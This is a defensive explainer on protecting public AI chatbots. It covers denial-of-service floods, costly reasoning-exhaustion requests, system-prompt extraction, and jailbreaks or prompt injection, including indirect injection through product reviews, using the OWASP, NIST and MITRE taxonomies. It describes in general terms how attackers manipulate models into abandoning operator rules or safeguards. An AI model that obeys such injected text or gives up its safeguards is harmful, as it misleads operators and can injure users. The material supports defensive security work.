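# Defending public AI chatbots against denial of service, system-prompt extraction and jailbreaks

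## What a public chatbot service is made of, and what attackers want from it

A public AI chatbot answers typed messages from anyone who opens a web page or an app. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. Companies measure use in tokens and usually charge by the token. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the organisation that runs the chatbot for the public. The operator may be the developer itself, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, or a bank, a city council or a shop that rents the model from someone else.

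Anyone can write to a public chatbot, including people who want to break it. Denial of service makes the chatbot slow or unavailable to its real users by exhausting its capacity. System-prompt extraction gets the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's messages and usually keeps hidden. A jailbreak uses prompts to get the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

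### One request, from the customer to the model and back

A hypothetical retailer's support chatbot answers 1 million requests a day, an average of about 11.6 a second. An evening peak might reach three times that rate. If each answer takes five seconds to produce, the service has about 58 answers in progress on average and about 174 at the peak. The retailer needs enough capacity for the peak, plus a margin.

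Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The message first reaches the network edge, the outermost layer of servers, often owned by a company that specialises in carrying internet traffic. The edge accepts the connection, discards traffic that plainly does not come from customers and passes the rest inward. Rejecting a request here takes very little computing power because no model runs at the edge.

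Next the service identifies the user, by account if they have logged in and otherwise by little more than a network address. It then applies a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens one user, account or address may use in a given time. The limit depends on reliable identification, because someone with a thousand addresses gets a separate allowance for each one.

The retailer's software now assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which gives the chatbot's name, the returns policy, the tone to take and the subjects to avoid. It then adds any earlier messages in the conversation, perhaps the customer's order record, and the new question. If the system prompt is 1,500 tokens long and the question is 60, the retailer wrote 96% of those two parts combined.

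An input check may screen the request before the model starts work. This check is often a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller automated system that judges requests or answers and can block them. A harmless request that it blocks is called a false positive. At this scale, if nearly all the traffic is harmless and the classifier blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it turns away about 1,000 customers a day.

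The next step is inference, which means running the trained model to answer the request. The model can process the whole input more or less at once, but it writes the answer token by token. In the simplest arrangement, each new token takes another pass through the model, so an answer of 250 tokens takes about 250 passes. The cost of a request therefore depends heavily on the length of the answer, which nobody knows when the request arrives. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before the answer, and the operator pays for those tokens even if the customer never sees them.

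The service runs an output check on the answer and then sends it to the customer. Many services display an answer while it is still being generated, so the check has to work on unfinished text. Holding the answer back until it is complete lets the check cover the full text, but the customer waits longer.

### Where each attack strikes

Denial of service can target either end of this path. In a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once, which strains the edge and the rate limit first. Another kind of attack uses a few requests that each need far more computing than a normal one. These can pass the edge unnoticed and do their damage during inference. In the retailer's case, 60 requests that each kept the model busy for five minutes would roughly double the average load for those five minutes but add less than 2% to the number of requests, so an operator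 who watches only the request count would miss the attack.

In both cases the retailer loses availability, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* as other users' timely and consistent access to the system. The retailer may also lose money. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses the term "denial of wallet" for a mass of requests that runs up the bill of a service that pays by use. The chatbot may stay responsive throughout such an attack, in which case the retailer learns of it from the invoice.

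Extraction and jailbreaks come in through the ordinary message box, often too slowly for any rate limit to catch, and take effect during inference. Extraction compromises the confidentiality of the operator's instructions. Even without seeing the prompt, an attacker can work out many of its rules by sending messages and watching the results, as OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* points out.

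In a jailbreak, the retailer and the developer lose control over what the model does. The chatbot might write abuse under the shop's name, or give a stranger dangerous instructions that the developer trained it to withhold. A jailbreak can do more harm if the chatbot can also take actions, such as issuing refunds. NIST notes that an attacker can then use prompts to manipulate the model's tools and so reach the systems behind the model.

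### Why a model cannot reliably keep instructions and messages apart

Programmers solved a similar problem in ordinary software long ago. A shop's database takes commands and also stores text that customers type, such as their names. If a programmer pastes a customer's text into a command, a malicious customer can type something that the database will execute. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database treats the text as a value to store, whatever it contains.

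A language model has no such separate slot. The system prompt, the order record and the customer's message reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it computes each next token from everything that came before. Markers show where the operator's text ends and the customer's begins, but the markers are tokens too. Developers train models on examples to give the operator's text more weight. This produces a strong tendency, but it can fail on a message unlike those examples. NIST attributes many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel and compares it with the old database flaw. According to Respan, a company that sells tools for such applications, OWASP likewise says in its 2026 guidance that there is no clean equivalent of the parameterised query for language models.

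A chatbot's model can't ignore every instruction in the customer's part of the input, because the service exists to follow instructions such as "Answer in Spanish" and "make it shorter". The model has to distinguish legitimate requests from illegitimate ones, and it does this with the same learned mechanisms that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

Safety training has a related weakness, which NIST explains in two general ways. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for cases where the model follows the instructions instead of refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some harmful requests that it has not learned to refuse.

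NIST advises designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. If the retailer wants no refund above $100 without human approval, the payment system has to enforce that limit, because an instruction in the system prompt can only make a breach less likely.

The shared channel also explains why people often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Prompt injection uses text in the model's input to override the operator's instructions, whether the user typed that text or it came from a document. A jailbreak gets past the safeguards against harmful or forbidden output, and can work even when the operator has given no instructions.

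A customer who talks the retailer's chatbot into promising a discount that its prompt rules out has carried out a prompt injection, even though the attack didn't have to overcome the model's safety training. A customer who gets weapons advice out of it has jailbroken it. Many attacks are both, and people use the terms differently. Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, notes that OWASP's 2025 list and the ATLAS catalogue of the research organisation MITRE both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It also notes that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Buyers should therefore ask which attacks a product covers.

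When the hostile text comes from a third party, NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. If the retailer's chatbot reads product reviews to answer product questions, anyone who can post a review can get text into the model's input. The customer in the conversation may be the victim, and a rate limit on that customer won't stop the attack.

### Who attacks, and why

Political groups want an outage that people notice, and one claimed responsibility for the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. Criminals may want to cause an outage so they can demand payment to end it. Other attackers want the model's help with fraud or more serious crimes, or hope to find something valuable in the system prompt. Some operators have put passwords and access keys there, which OWASP warns against.

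A competitor may want the system prompt, since a good one can take months of trial and error to write. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* describes such prompts as valuable intellectual property and part of a provider's competitive advantage. OWASP advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret, so the two bodies differ on how much a leak matters. Competitors may also harvest a chatbot's answers in bulk to train their own model. OWASP classifies this copying as unbounded consumption because it depends on the same lack of limits as a flood of requests.

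Much of the probing of prompts probably comes from curious users who want to know the chatbot's instructions. Some publish what they find, and the references in OWASP's entry include several public collections of leaked prompts. Other users have nothing against the retailer and just want a free general-purpose model, which its support chatbot can provide.

Researchers attack chatbots to find weaknesses before others do. This work is called red-teaming when the operator or developer has authorised it, and some companies pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw they report. On the server, the researchers' messages look much like anyone else's.

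One of these aims can also lead to another. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, describes discovering system prompts as a way to learn what a system can do and get around its guardrails. Extracting a prompt may therefore be the first step in a jailbreak, so an operator who sees someone probing for instructions has some reason to watch what that person tries next.

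### The developer's position and the operator's

A developer can change the model through safety training, run classifiers across all its traffic, and notice when an attack on one customer later appears at another. An operator that rents the model, such as the retailer, can do none of this, but it can rewrite its system prompt, tighten its rate limits, add its own checks and remove tools from the chatbot, most of it within a day. The retailer also knows what its customers normally ask, which the developer does not, so it can more easily notice when its support chatbot suddenly receives chemistry questions.

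NIST notes that a flaw in one widely used model can affect many of the applications built on it, and that each application adds risks of its own, such as exposure of its data. If the developer's service goes down, the retailer's chatbot goes down too, however well the retailer has protected its own systems.

Some operators avoid that dependence by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on machines they control. They must then protect and supply those machines themselves. Attackers can also download the model and study it without sending the operator any requests. NIST reports that some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones.

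### How the official lists name these threats

Most of the vocabulary an operator will meet in contracts and audits comes from three public references. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications ranks risks, NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August 2026, so the 2025 numbering is out of date. The table's ranks for the new edition follow the order in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

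| Attack | OWASP 2025 | OWASP 2026 | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Unbounded Consumption (10th) | Unbounded Consumption (6th) | Availability breakdown | Impact, a tactic that includes disrupting availability |
| System-prompt extraction | System Prompt Leakage (7th) | Hidden Context Exposure (8th) | Prompt extraction, a form of privacy compromise | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) |
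| Jailbreak | Prompt Injection (1st) | Prompt Injection (1st) | Jailbreaking, a form of misuse enablement | AML.T0054 |

OWASP's entry on consumption concerns excessive use of the model. It largely excludes floods of raw traffic that overwhelm the network before any request reaches the model, which older guidance on DDoS covers. According to a summary by the security-testing company Invicti, the 2026 version of the entry puts more weight on the resources that reasoning models can use up and on cost asymmetry, the gap between what a request costs its sender and what it costs the service.

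OWASP widened that category when it changed the name from System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure. According to SecureFlag, a company that trains programmers in security, the category now covers everything in the model's input that the user does not normally see. For the retailer, this would include the order records and internal documents that its software adds to the prompt. The category is now close to NIST's glossary entry for *prompt extraction*, which already included other hidden information in the model's context.

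An attack can rank high without being common. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with data from thousands of incidents. Prompt injection stayed first, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Some of that gap may come from reporting, since an operator can log an outage but may never learn of a successful jailbreak. The ranking also covers all kinds of applications, including agents that act with little supervision. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than is safe, rose to third place in 2026. It matters a good deal to the retailer if the chatbot can issue refunds, but hardly at all if it can only answer questions.

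## Keeping the service available during floods of traffic

A DDoS attack can fill a chatbot's internet connection with meaningless data, or it can send realistic requests that keep the model busy. Filters at the network edge have more trouble blocking the realistic requests, and the operator may not know for hours whether they come from attackers or a sudden crowd of customers.

### Packet floods and request floods

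A packet flood, which engineers call a network-layer attack, sends data faster than the victim's connection or network equipment can take it in. Many attackers use reflection. They send small queries to open servers on the internet and forge the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This traffic contains no question for the chatbot, so the edge can drop all of it, as long as its bandwidth exceeds the attackers'.

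The retailer's own connection probably lacks the capacity to absorb a flood of traffic. If each exchange with a customer takes 10 kilobytes, the evening peak of about 35 requests a second uses less than 3 megabits per second. Cloudflare (2026), which sells traffic filtering, says an attack of 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website. The largest attacks are more than 10,000 times that size.

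A request flood, or HTTP attack, uses the same format as an ordinary visit to a web page. Each request is for something the service offers, so the edge has to filter requests by who sent them and how they look. Some attackers target the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The security firm CrowdStrike told Krebs on Security (2024) that the hacker group Anonymous Sudan typically targeted API endpoints.

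Every request that gets past the edge and the input checks takes up time and memory on graphics processing units (GPUs), the scarce and expensive chips that run the model. During a conversation, the system keeps intermediate results in fast memory attached to the GPU, which all users share. An OpenAI engineer quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, called this memory one of the company's most valuable commodities and frequently the bottleneck. When it fills up, the system discards the oldest results, and if the user they belonged to writes again, it has to recompute the whole conversation. A flood of new conversations can therefore increase the computation needed for genuine ones, and the load can grow faster than the number of requests.

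Suppose the retailer has capacity for 45 requests a second, 30% above its peak. About 10 extra requests a second at its evening peak would use up that margin, even if none needed an unusual amount of computation. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) found that 4% of HTTP attacks that quarter exceeded a million requests a second. One ten-thousandth of that rate, 100 requests a second, would be more than twice the retailer's capacity.

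### How common the attacks are

Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million packet floods in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes and 98% stayed below 1 gigabit per second. Attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests this may be because police broke up four large botnets, networks of hijacked devices, earlier in the year. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* recorded a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second in late 2025.

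Cloudflare's figures are useful for judging how large attacks are and how long they last, although the company has an interest in making the threat look large and counts only traffic that its own systems classed as an attack. The figures are much less informative about chatbots. Yoachimik and Pacheco reported that HTTP attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI companies rose by as much as 347% month over month in September 2025, but they gave no starting volume, so the attacks may have been large or small. Neither of Cloudflare's 2026 reports names a chatbot among the victims.

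### ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025

ChatGPT had intermittent outages in the second week of November 2023, just after OpenAI announced new features. On the morning of November 8, it went down for about 90 minutes, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first blamed the outages on high demand for the new features.

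OpenAI's public log for that day, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins at 12:03 Pacific time. At 12:41 OpenAI posted that it had put a fix in place, but at 17:23 it was still seeing outages. It first mentioned "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" at 19:49, nearly eight hours after the first entry, and closed the incident at 13:21 the next day. The log does not identify the attacker or give the attack's volume or method. It lists the API among the affected services, so companies in the retailer's position had trouble too.

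Anonymous Sudan used the messaging service Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack. SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* reported at the time that the group said it targeted OpenAI because the company was American and, in the group's view, cooperated with Israel. The group also threatened further attacks unless OpenAI changed the chatbot's behaviour and dismissed its head of research, according to an affidavit by the FBI agent Elliott Peterson in *Complaint USA v. Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer*.

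Peterson's investigation concluded that people based in Sudan led the group, although it sometimes seemed to work with the pro-Russian Killnet. Early reports had linked the group to Russia. SecurityWeek wrote that it did not appear to have any ties to Sudan, and that some in the industry suspected an affiliation with the Russian government. The attacks also served as advertising for the group's attack tool, which it rented out for as little as $150 a day, Krebs on Security reported. Peterson found logs of more than 35,000 attacks in about a year.

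In October 2024 the US government announced charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, for conspiring to damage protected computers. Ahmed, the younger brother, faced three further counts and could receive a life sentence because of an attack on a Los Angeles hospital, not the one on OpenAI (Insurance Journal, 2024). The brothers had been in custody outside the United States since March 2024, when the US government also seized the group's servers. Their extradition was still uncertain when the charges were announced, and the charges remain allegations unless a court convicts them.

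Peterson's affidavit and OpenAI's log together are good evidence that an attack took place and that Anonymous Sudan carried it out. The group's claim alone would have been weak evidence, because in March 2024 it posted a screenshot of a Facebook outage among its own claims, and Peterson learned through a third party that an internal problem had caused that outage.

The evidence on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is weaker. Its chatbot went offline in January 2025, soon after it became a rival to ChatGPT, in an incident blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks" against its servers. Data Privacy + Security Insider described the DDoS explanation as speculation. A newly famous chatbot also attracts many genuine users at once, and to an outside observer that surge would look much like an attack.

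### Telling an attack from demand or a fault

OpenAI's engineers once made the opposite mistake to Altman's: when ChatGPT launched, they took the surge of genuine users for a DDoS attack, according to The Stack. IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure* reported that in late 2025 Cloudflare, which specialises in recognising such attacks, investigated one of its own outages as a possible botnet attack before it found an internal fault.

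Most outages probably have innocent causes. Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed the problems that US users reported to its Downdetector service and counted the days when reports about a chatbot exceeded ten times that chatbot's daily median. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand, new model releases and platform instability, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026).

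Part of the increase may come from the way Ookla counts. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, so if Ookla took the median over the whole period, Claude would pass ten times its median more easily than ChatGPT, which had plenty of reports throughout. ChatGPT had the largest single spike, about 68,000 reports on December 2, 2025. User reports also don't show whether the cause was an attack or a crash.

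Some companies never explain their outages. DeepSeek gave no cause when it restored its chatbot on March 30, 2026, after an outage of 7 hours and 13 minutes (Love, 2026, *DeepSeek suffers 7-hour disruption as startup prepares next-gen AI model*). The public chatbot had not previously been down for more than two hours. Server failures or bugs in an update can cause such outages, according to Reuters, as cited by Jungco (2026) in *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide*.

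On September 3, 2026, three large services failed within two hours of one another. Anthropic reported errors in Claude from about 13:23 UTC, describing an "infrastructure issue". xAI reported Grok was down from 13:30, and OpenAI reported errors in ChatGPT shortly before 15:00. The companies identified no common cause, and the public status pages of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and of Cloudflare showed no major incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The timing may have been a coincidence, or the services may share a dependency that no status page covers.

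The retailer has better evidence about its own service than outsiders do. It can check these signs within a few minutes if it already keeps the records:

| Sign | Attack | Genuine demand | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Jumps with no event to explain it | Rises with a sale, a launch or late deliveries | Normal until errors start, then may jump as apps retry |
| Senders | Many new accounts, or addresses the shop rarely sees | Regular customers plus some newcomers | Regular customers |
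| Messages | Repetitive, or unrelated to the shop | Varied wording, often about one topic | Ordinary |
| Shop's other activity | Orders and page views stay flat | Orders or page views rise too | Orders may fall if the fault affects the shop |
| Start | Abrupt, at any hour | Follows customers' waking hours | Follows a software change or a supplier's incident |

Attackers can imitate most of this, but orders are the hardest to fake because real orders cost money. The number of requests can mislead the retailer most. Customers and apps both retry after an error, so a small fault can look like a flood of traffic.

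The retailer also needs to find the source of the failure. A login loop, a rate-limit error and a missing answer can all look like the same outage to a customer, but IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) lists login, model selection, cloud storage and bot protection among the possible sources. If the model provider responds quickly to a direct test message while customers get no answer, the problem is probably in the retailer's own systems or at the edge.

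The retailer loses money if it misjudges the cause of a traffic surge. If it mistakes a sale-day crowd for an attack, it blocks customers on its best sales day of the year. If it mistakes an attack for a crowd, it may rent more capacity and pay to answer the attackers' requests.

### Filters and limits

Edge filtering has to run all the time. Most attacks end within ten minutes, so an engineer who switches on a filter after seeing an alert will often be too late. Cloudflare uses this argument to sell automatic protection, but it's sound because even a short attack can leave a service with hours of repairs.

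Filters recognise a flood largely by its source. Yoachimik and Pacheco reported that nearly 70% of HTTP attacks came from botnets Cloudflare already knew, and that about 20% used fake browsers or had other suspicious features. The remaining 10% or so included generic floods and attacks on login pages. These shares cover only the attacks Cloudflare caught, so they don't measure how many got through.

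Filtering blocks some customers and puts others through extra checks. Someone who uses an old browser or a privacy service may look like a bot. The filter can also fail, as when a Cloudflare outage affected Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots. A shop that requires such a check has to decide in advance whether to let in everyone or no one if the check stops working.

Rate limits apply to traffic that passes the edge. Suppose the retailer lets each account send ten messages a minute, which is more than most people type. At that rate, 62 accounts can use up the spare capacity at the evening peak, and an attacker with 1,000 accounts can send 167 requests a second within the limit. Lowering the limit to one message a minute would make normal conversation impossible and still let those 1,000 accounts send 17 requests a second, which is more than the spare capacity.

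The retailer therefore has to make accounts harder to obtain. It can verify a phone number, or limit how many accounts one IP address may open in a day. If these checks hold an attacker to 100 new accounts a day, collecting 1,000 takes ten days instead of an afternoon. The checks also get in the way of real customers, since some have no phone number and others bought as guests and only want to know where their parcel is. Limits by IP address are cruder, because hundreds of people in an office, at a university or on a mobile network may share one address.

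A patient attacker can still collect enough accounts to flood the service, so the retailer also needs a cap on total requests. If it admits no more than 45 requests a second, the model keeps working, but when 167 hostile requests and 35 genuine ones arrive each second, a genuine request has only a 22% chance of getting in. The retailer can improve those odds by adding a cap of 10 requests a second for all accounts less than 30 days old combined. If nine in ten genuine requests come from older accounts, all of those now get through.

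| Rules during an attack from 1,000 new accounts | Requests reaching the model per second | Genuine requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per account only | 201, with capacity for 45 | Few, and unpredictably |
| Limit per account and total cap | 45 | 22% |
| Both, plus a shared cap for new accounts | 41 | 91% |

New customers bear nearly all of the remaining loss, since only about 6% of their requests get an answer. An attacker who opens accounts and waits a month would also count as an old customer. The retailer could use past purchases instead of account age, which would make each hostile account more expensive but would treat people who have never bought anything as new customers for longer.

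### Queues, spare capacity and substitutes

A queue lets the service handle short bursts of requests. If requests exceed capacity by 20 a second, 1,200 people are waiting after one minute, and the last of them waits about 27 seconds. After ten minutes the queue holds 12,000 people and the wait is almost four and a half minutes. Many customers will have left or sent the question again by then, so the service uses capacity on answers that nobody reads. A queue therefore needs a maximum length. When it is full, the service should quickly refuse new requests and tell customers when to try again.

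The retailer might decide who waits by priority, serving customers with an open order first, then other known customers, then everyone else. This protects the people who most need support, but a first-time visitor with an urgent question may wait behind a regular customer with a minor one.

Spare capacity helps with both attacks and genuine crowds, but it is expensive. Doubling the retailer's capacity to 90 requests a second raises the number of accounts an attacker needs at the peak from 62 to about 330. The retailer pays for the extra hardware every day, and its customers may eventually pay through higher prices. Renting capacity automatically when traffic rises is cheaper on quiet days, but GPUs may be scarce when the retailer needs them, and a flood can cause a large bill if there is no spending limit.

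When the main model is unavailable, a smaller one can answer simple questions, or the retailer can show a parcel-tracking page that needs no model. Customers get plainer and sometimes worse answers. The retailer has to test its instructions and safeguards on the smaller model beforehand, because a system prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another.

A second provider protects the service if an attack, a fault or a government order like the one that suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 takes down the first. This protection is much weaker if both providers depend on the same supplier. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business led to more than 315,000 US problem reports, and a fault in a Microsoft cloud service nine days later led to nearly 96,000. ICT Business cites both to show how cloud failures can spread to AI platforms. The retailer should ask each provider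 which cloud, network edge and login service it uses.

Providers with separate infrastructure can still fail together if one goes down and its customers rush to the other. Nobody has shown that this happened on September 3, 2026, but a retailer that planned to switch from Claude to ChatGPT that day might have found both having problems. Reserving capacity with the second provider reduces the risk, but the retailer pays for it even in months when it goes unused. The second provider would also handle shoppers' messages, so the retailer needs to check its privacy terms.

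### What to tell users

A status page should show which functions are failing for customers, since when, and when the next update will come. The retailer can add the cause once it has evidence for it. On November 8, 2023, OpenAI announced a fix, then reported more than four hours later that the outages were continuing. A business that had read only the first notice might have sent its staff back to a tool that did not work. The retailer should host its status page separately from the chatbot so that one failure doesn't take down both.

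Publicity can help attackers too. Peterson wrote that Anonymous Sudan posted third-party reports of website outages as proof of its power, alongside advertisements for its service. During an attack, the retailer can withhold details of its filters and limits, then publish a fuller account afterwards. Customers still need to know that the chatbot is down and how to reach a person, or they will keep resending their questions and add to the load.

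## Limiting how much computing one request can use

Chatbot requests vary enormously in how much computing they use, so a single message from one user may use more than twenty from another. An attacker can exploit this to deny service with a few requests that each use a lot of computing. Rate limits and edge filters mostly miss this kind of attack because they count requests or check where they come from. The operator therefore also has to limit how much computing each request can use.

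### Where the cost comes from

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that one company's platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Inputs ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, and most outputs from 10 to 1,000. A model reads its input all at once but writes one token at a time, so input length mostly determined how long users waited for the first word, and output length determined how long the whole request took. Days with similar numbers of requests could involve quite different amounts of work.

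Hidden reasoning makes the amount of computing vary more between requests. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text, most of it reasoning, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote in response to harmless questions. The model wrote an average of 1,394 tokens for short factual questions and 12,662 for problems from a mathematics competition.

A chatbot with tools calls the model several times for one task. It might look up an order, read the result, check the returns policy and then issue a refund. At each step, the model usually receives everything from the earlier steps again. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) tested such agents on simulated customer-service tasks. Without special limits, an agent used about 93,000 tokens per retail task with one model and 72,000 with another, compared with the roughly 1,800 the retailer's chatbot needs to tell a customer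 where a parcel is.

Users also slow one another down because a GPU works on many answers at once, adding a token to each in every pass. When one answer ends, the software admits another request from the queue (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*). A very long answer keeps its place for thousands of passes and takes up more memory as it grows, so the operator has to plan for the longest request it accepts. In *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) calculated that one set-up had room for 128 requests at a time if each could reach 8,000 tokens, but only 16 if each could reach 64,000.

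For an operator that pays by use, the result is denial of wallet, which *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls economic denial of service. Suppose the retailer pays $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A normal request costs about 0.28 cents, so a million requests a day cost $2,810. A request that makes the model generate 16,000 tokens costs about 8 cents, or 29 times as much. If attackers send 10,000 of these in a day, they raise the number of requests by 1% and the bill by 29%.

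### When one request in ten is costly

Liu, Wang and colleagues also simulated how requests that need a lot of computing affect a server. They used one machine with eight GPUs, which handled requests one at a time in order of arrival. The normal traffic was 100 short factual questions, and they replaced up to 10% of these with malicious requests. They repeated the test with four caps on response length.

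With a cap of 32,000 tokens and 10% malicious traffic, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time. The server's throughput fell from 8.52 normal requests a minute to 4.28.

A short formula connects the two percentages. Let *f* be the fraction of requests that are costly and *r* the cost of each one, measured in normal requests. Out of 100 requests with *f* = 0.1, the 90 normal ones cost 90 units and the ten costly ones cost 10*r*. In general, the costly requests' share of the computing is

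*fr* / (1 − *f* + *fr*).

Setting this equal to 0.643 with *f* = 0.1 gives *r* = (0.643 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.357), or about 16. If the operator can hold *r* to 4, the share falls to 0.4 / 1.3, or about 31%. The simulation's results with lower caps fit the formula well, as the table shows, with the formula's values in the third column.

| Cap on response (tokens) | Computing time taken by the malicious 10% | Implied *r* | Normal requests per minute, before and during the attack |
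|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 8.52 → 4.28 |

If the number of requests stays the same, the total load grows by a factor of 1 − *f* + *fr*, which is 2.5 when *r* is 16 and 1.3 when *r* is 4. The retailer has capacity for 30% more than its evening peak, so it could only just handle the load when *r* is 4 and could not handle it when *r* is 16.

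The value of 16 is uncertain. If malicious requests take 64.3% of the time, normal throughput should fall to 35.7% of its earlier level, but it fell only to 50%. The normal questions that remained in the attacked run must have taken less time than the original average, perhaps because the replaced ones included some long ones. Each malicious request took 11 to 12 times as long as the original average. The sample was also tiny. With 100 requests, the run with 1% malicious traffic had only one malicious request, which took 20.7% of the time and implies an *r* of 26.

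The average processing time per request also doesn't show how long people wait. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals, the average wait depends on the mean of the squared processing times, so a few very long requests cause much more delay than the same work spread evenly. If 90% of requests take 1 unit of time and 10% take 16, people wait about four times as long as they would if every request took 2.5, although the total work is the same. The simulated server did not batch requests, though. A service that does can keep answering normal questions alongside a long one until its memory runs short, so the simulation probably overstates the delay for such a service.

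Tools can make *r* much larger than 16. Chen and colleagues cite a study of agents in which attacks multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. At that ratio, attacks making up one request in a thousand would use about 40% of the computing.

### Caps on answers and reasoning

Capping output is the most direct way to limit *r*, and the evidence for it is fairly good. *Chatter Attack* (2026) compared several defences in a simulated service, where one measure of load rose from 2.2 in normal use to 17.4 under attack.

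| Defence | Load during the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 |
| Limit on output tokens | 6.2 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 |
| Blocking the attacker's one IP address | 7.4 |
| Detecting repetitive output | 9.1 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 |
| Blocking addresses when the attacker changes them | 19.3 |

The rate limit hardly helped, and blocking an address worked only while the attacker kept using it. Even the best defences left the load at nearly three times its normal level, so an operator who sets a cap still needs spare capacity.

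The retailer can set a strict cap because its answers are short. *FineServe* (2026), a study of requests to real services, found that most outputs had fewer than 300 tokens whatever the task. The retailer's answers average 250 tokens, so a cap of 1,000, including any hidden reasoning, would limit output to four times the average. The cap would cut off the answer to a customer who wants a detailed comparison of ten washing machines or the full warranty terms in another language. The retailer could send them a link to a page or split the answer into parts.

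A cap of 4,000 tokens is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because it would truncate long programs, reports and the typical answer to the competition problems in Liu, Wang and colleagues' test. They argue that operators of reasoning models often set caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason, and the attack did the most damage at those settings. Their longest-running set of malicious requests averaged 19,698 tokens on the same model, only about 1.6 times as many as the harmless mathematics problems, so an operator can't identify hostile requests by length alone.

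The operator can also ask the model to be brief. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, telling a model to reason concisely shortened responses by about 48%, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. This saves money on ordinary traffic, but the model may not follow the instruction, so only a limit that the serving software enforces sets a maximum. If the model reaches that limit while it is still reasoning, the operator pays for thousands of tokens and the customer gets no answer. Reasoning therefore needs its own lower limit that leaves room for a reply.

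Input length needs a cap too. The customers most likely to exceed it are those with complicated complaints who paste in a whole email exchange with the shop.

In *SHIELD*, Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage detector that checks requests before the model starts work, looking for those that would use a lot of computing. It compares a request with known attacks, searches it for known fragments, and uses a language model to classify whatever remains. The stages took 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. On four types of attack, the detector scored between 95 and 100 on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. Harmless requests go through all three stages, so a customer who would have waited five seconds waits nearly seven. The researchers chose a cautious threshold for the first stage because a looser one would block harmless requests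 that resemble attacks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested different detectors on newer attacks and got a much worse result, with their combination of input and output checks catching only 1.6% of the malicious requests. SHIELD might have done better, but its published tests do not include those requests. An operator that relies on detection has to keep up with new attacks, whereas a cap limits how much computing an attack can use even if nobody has seen it before.

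### Budgets for users and for tasks

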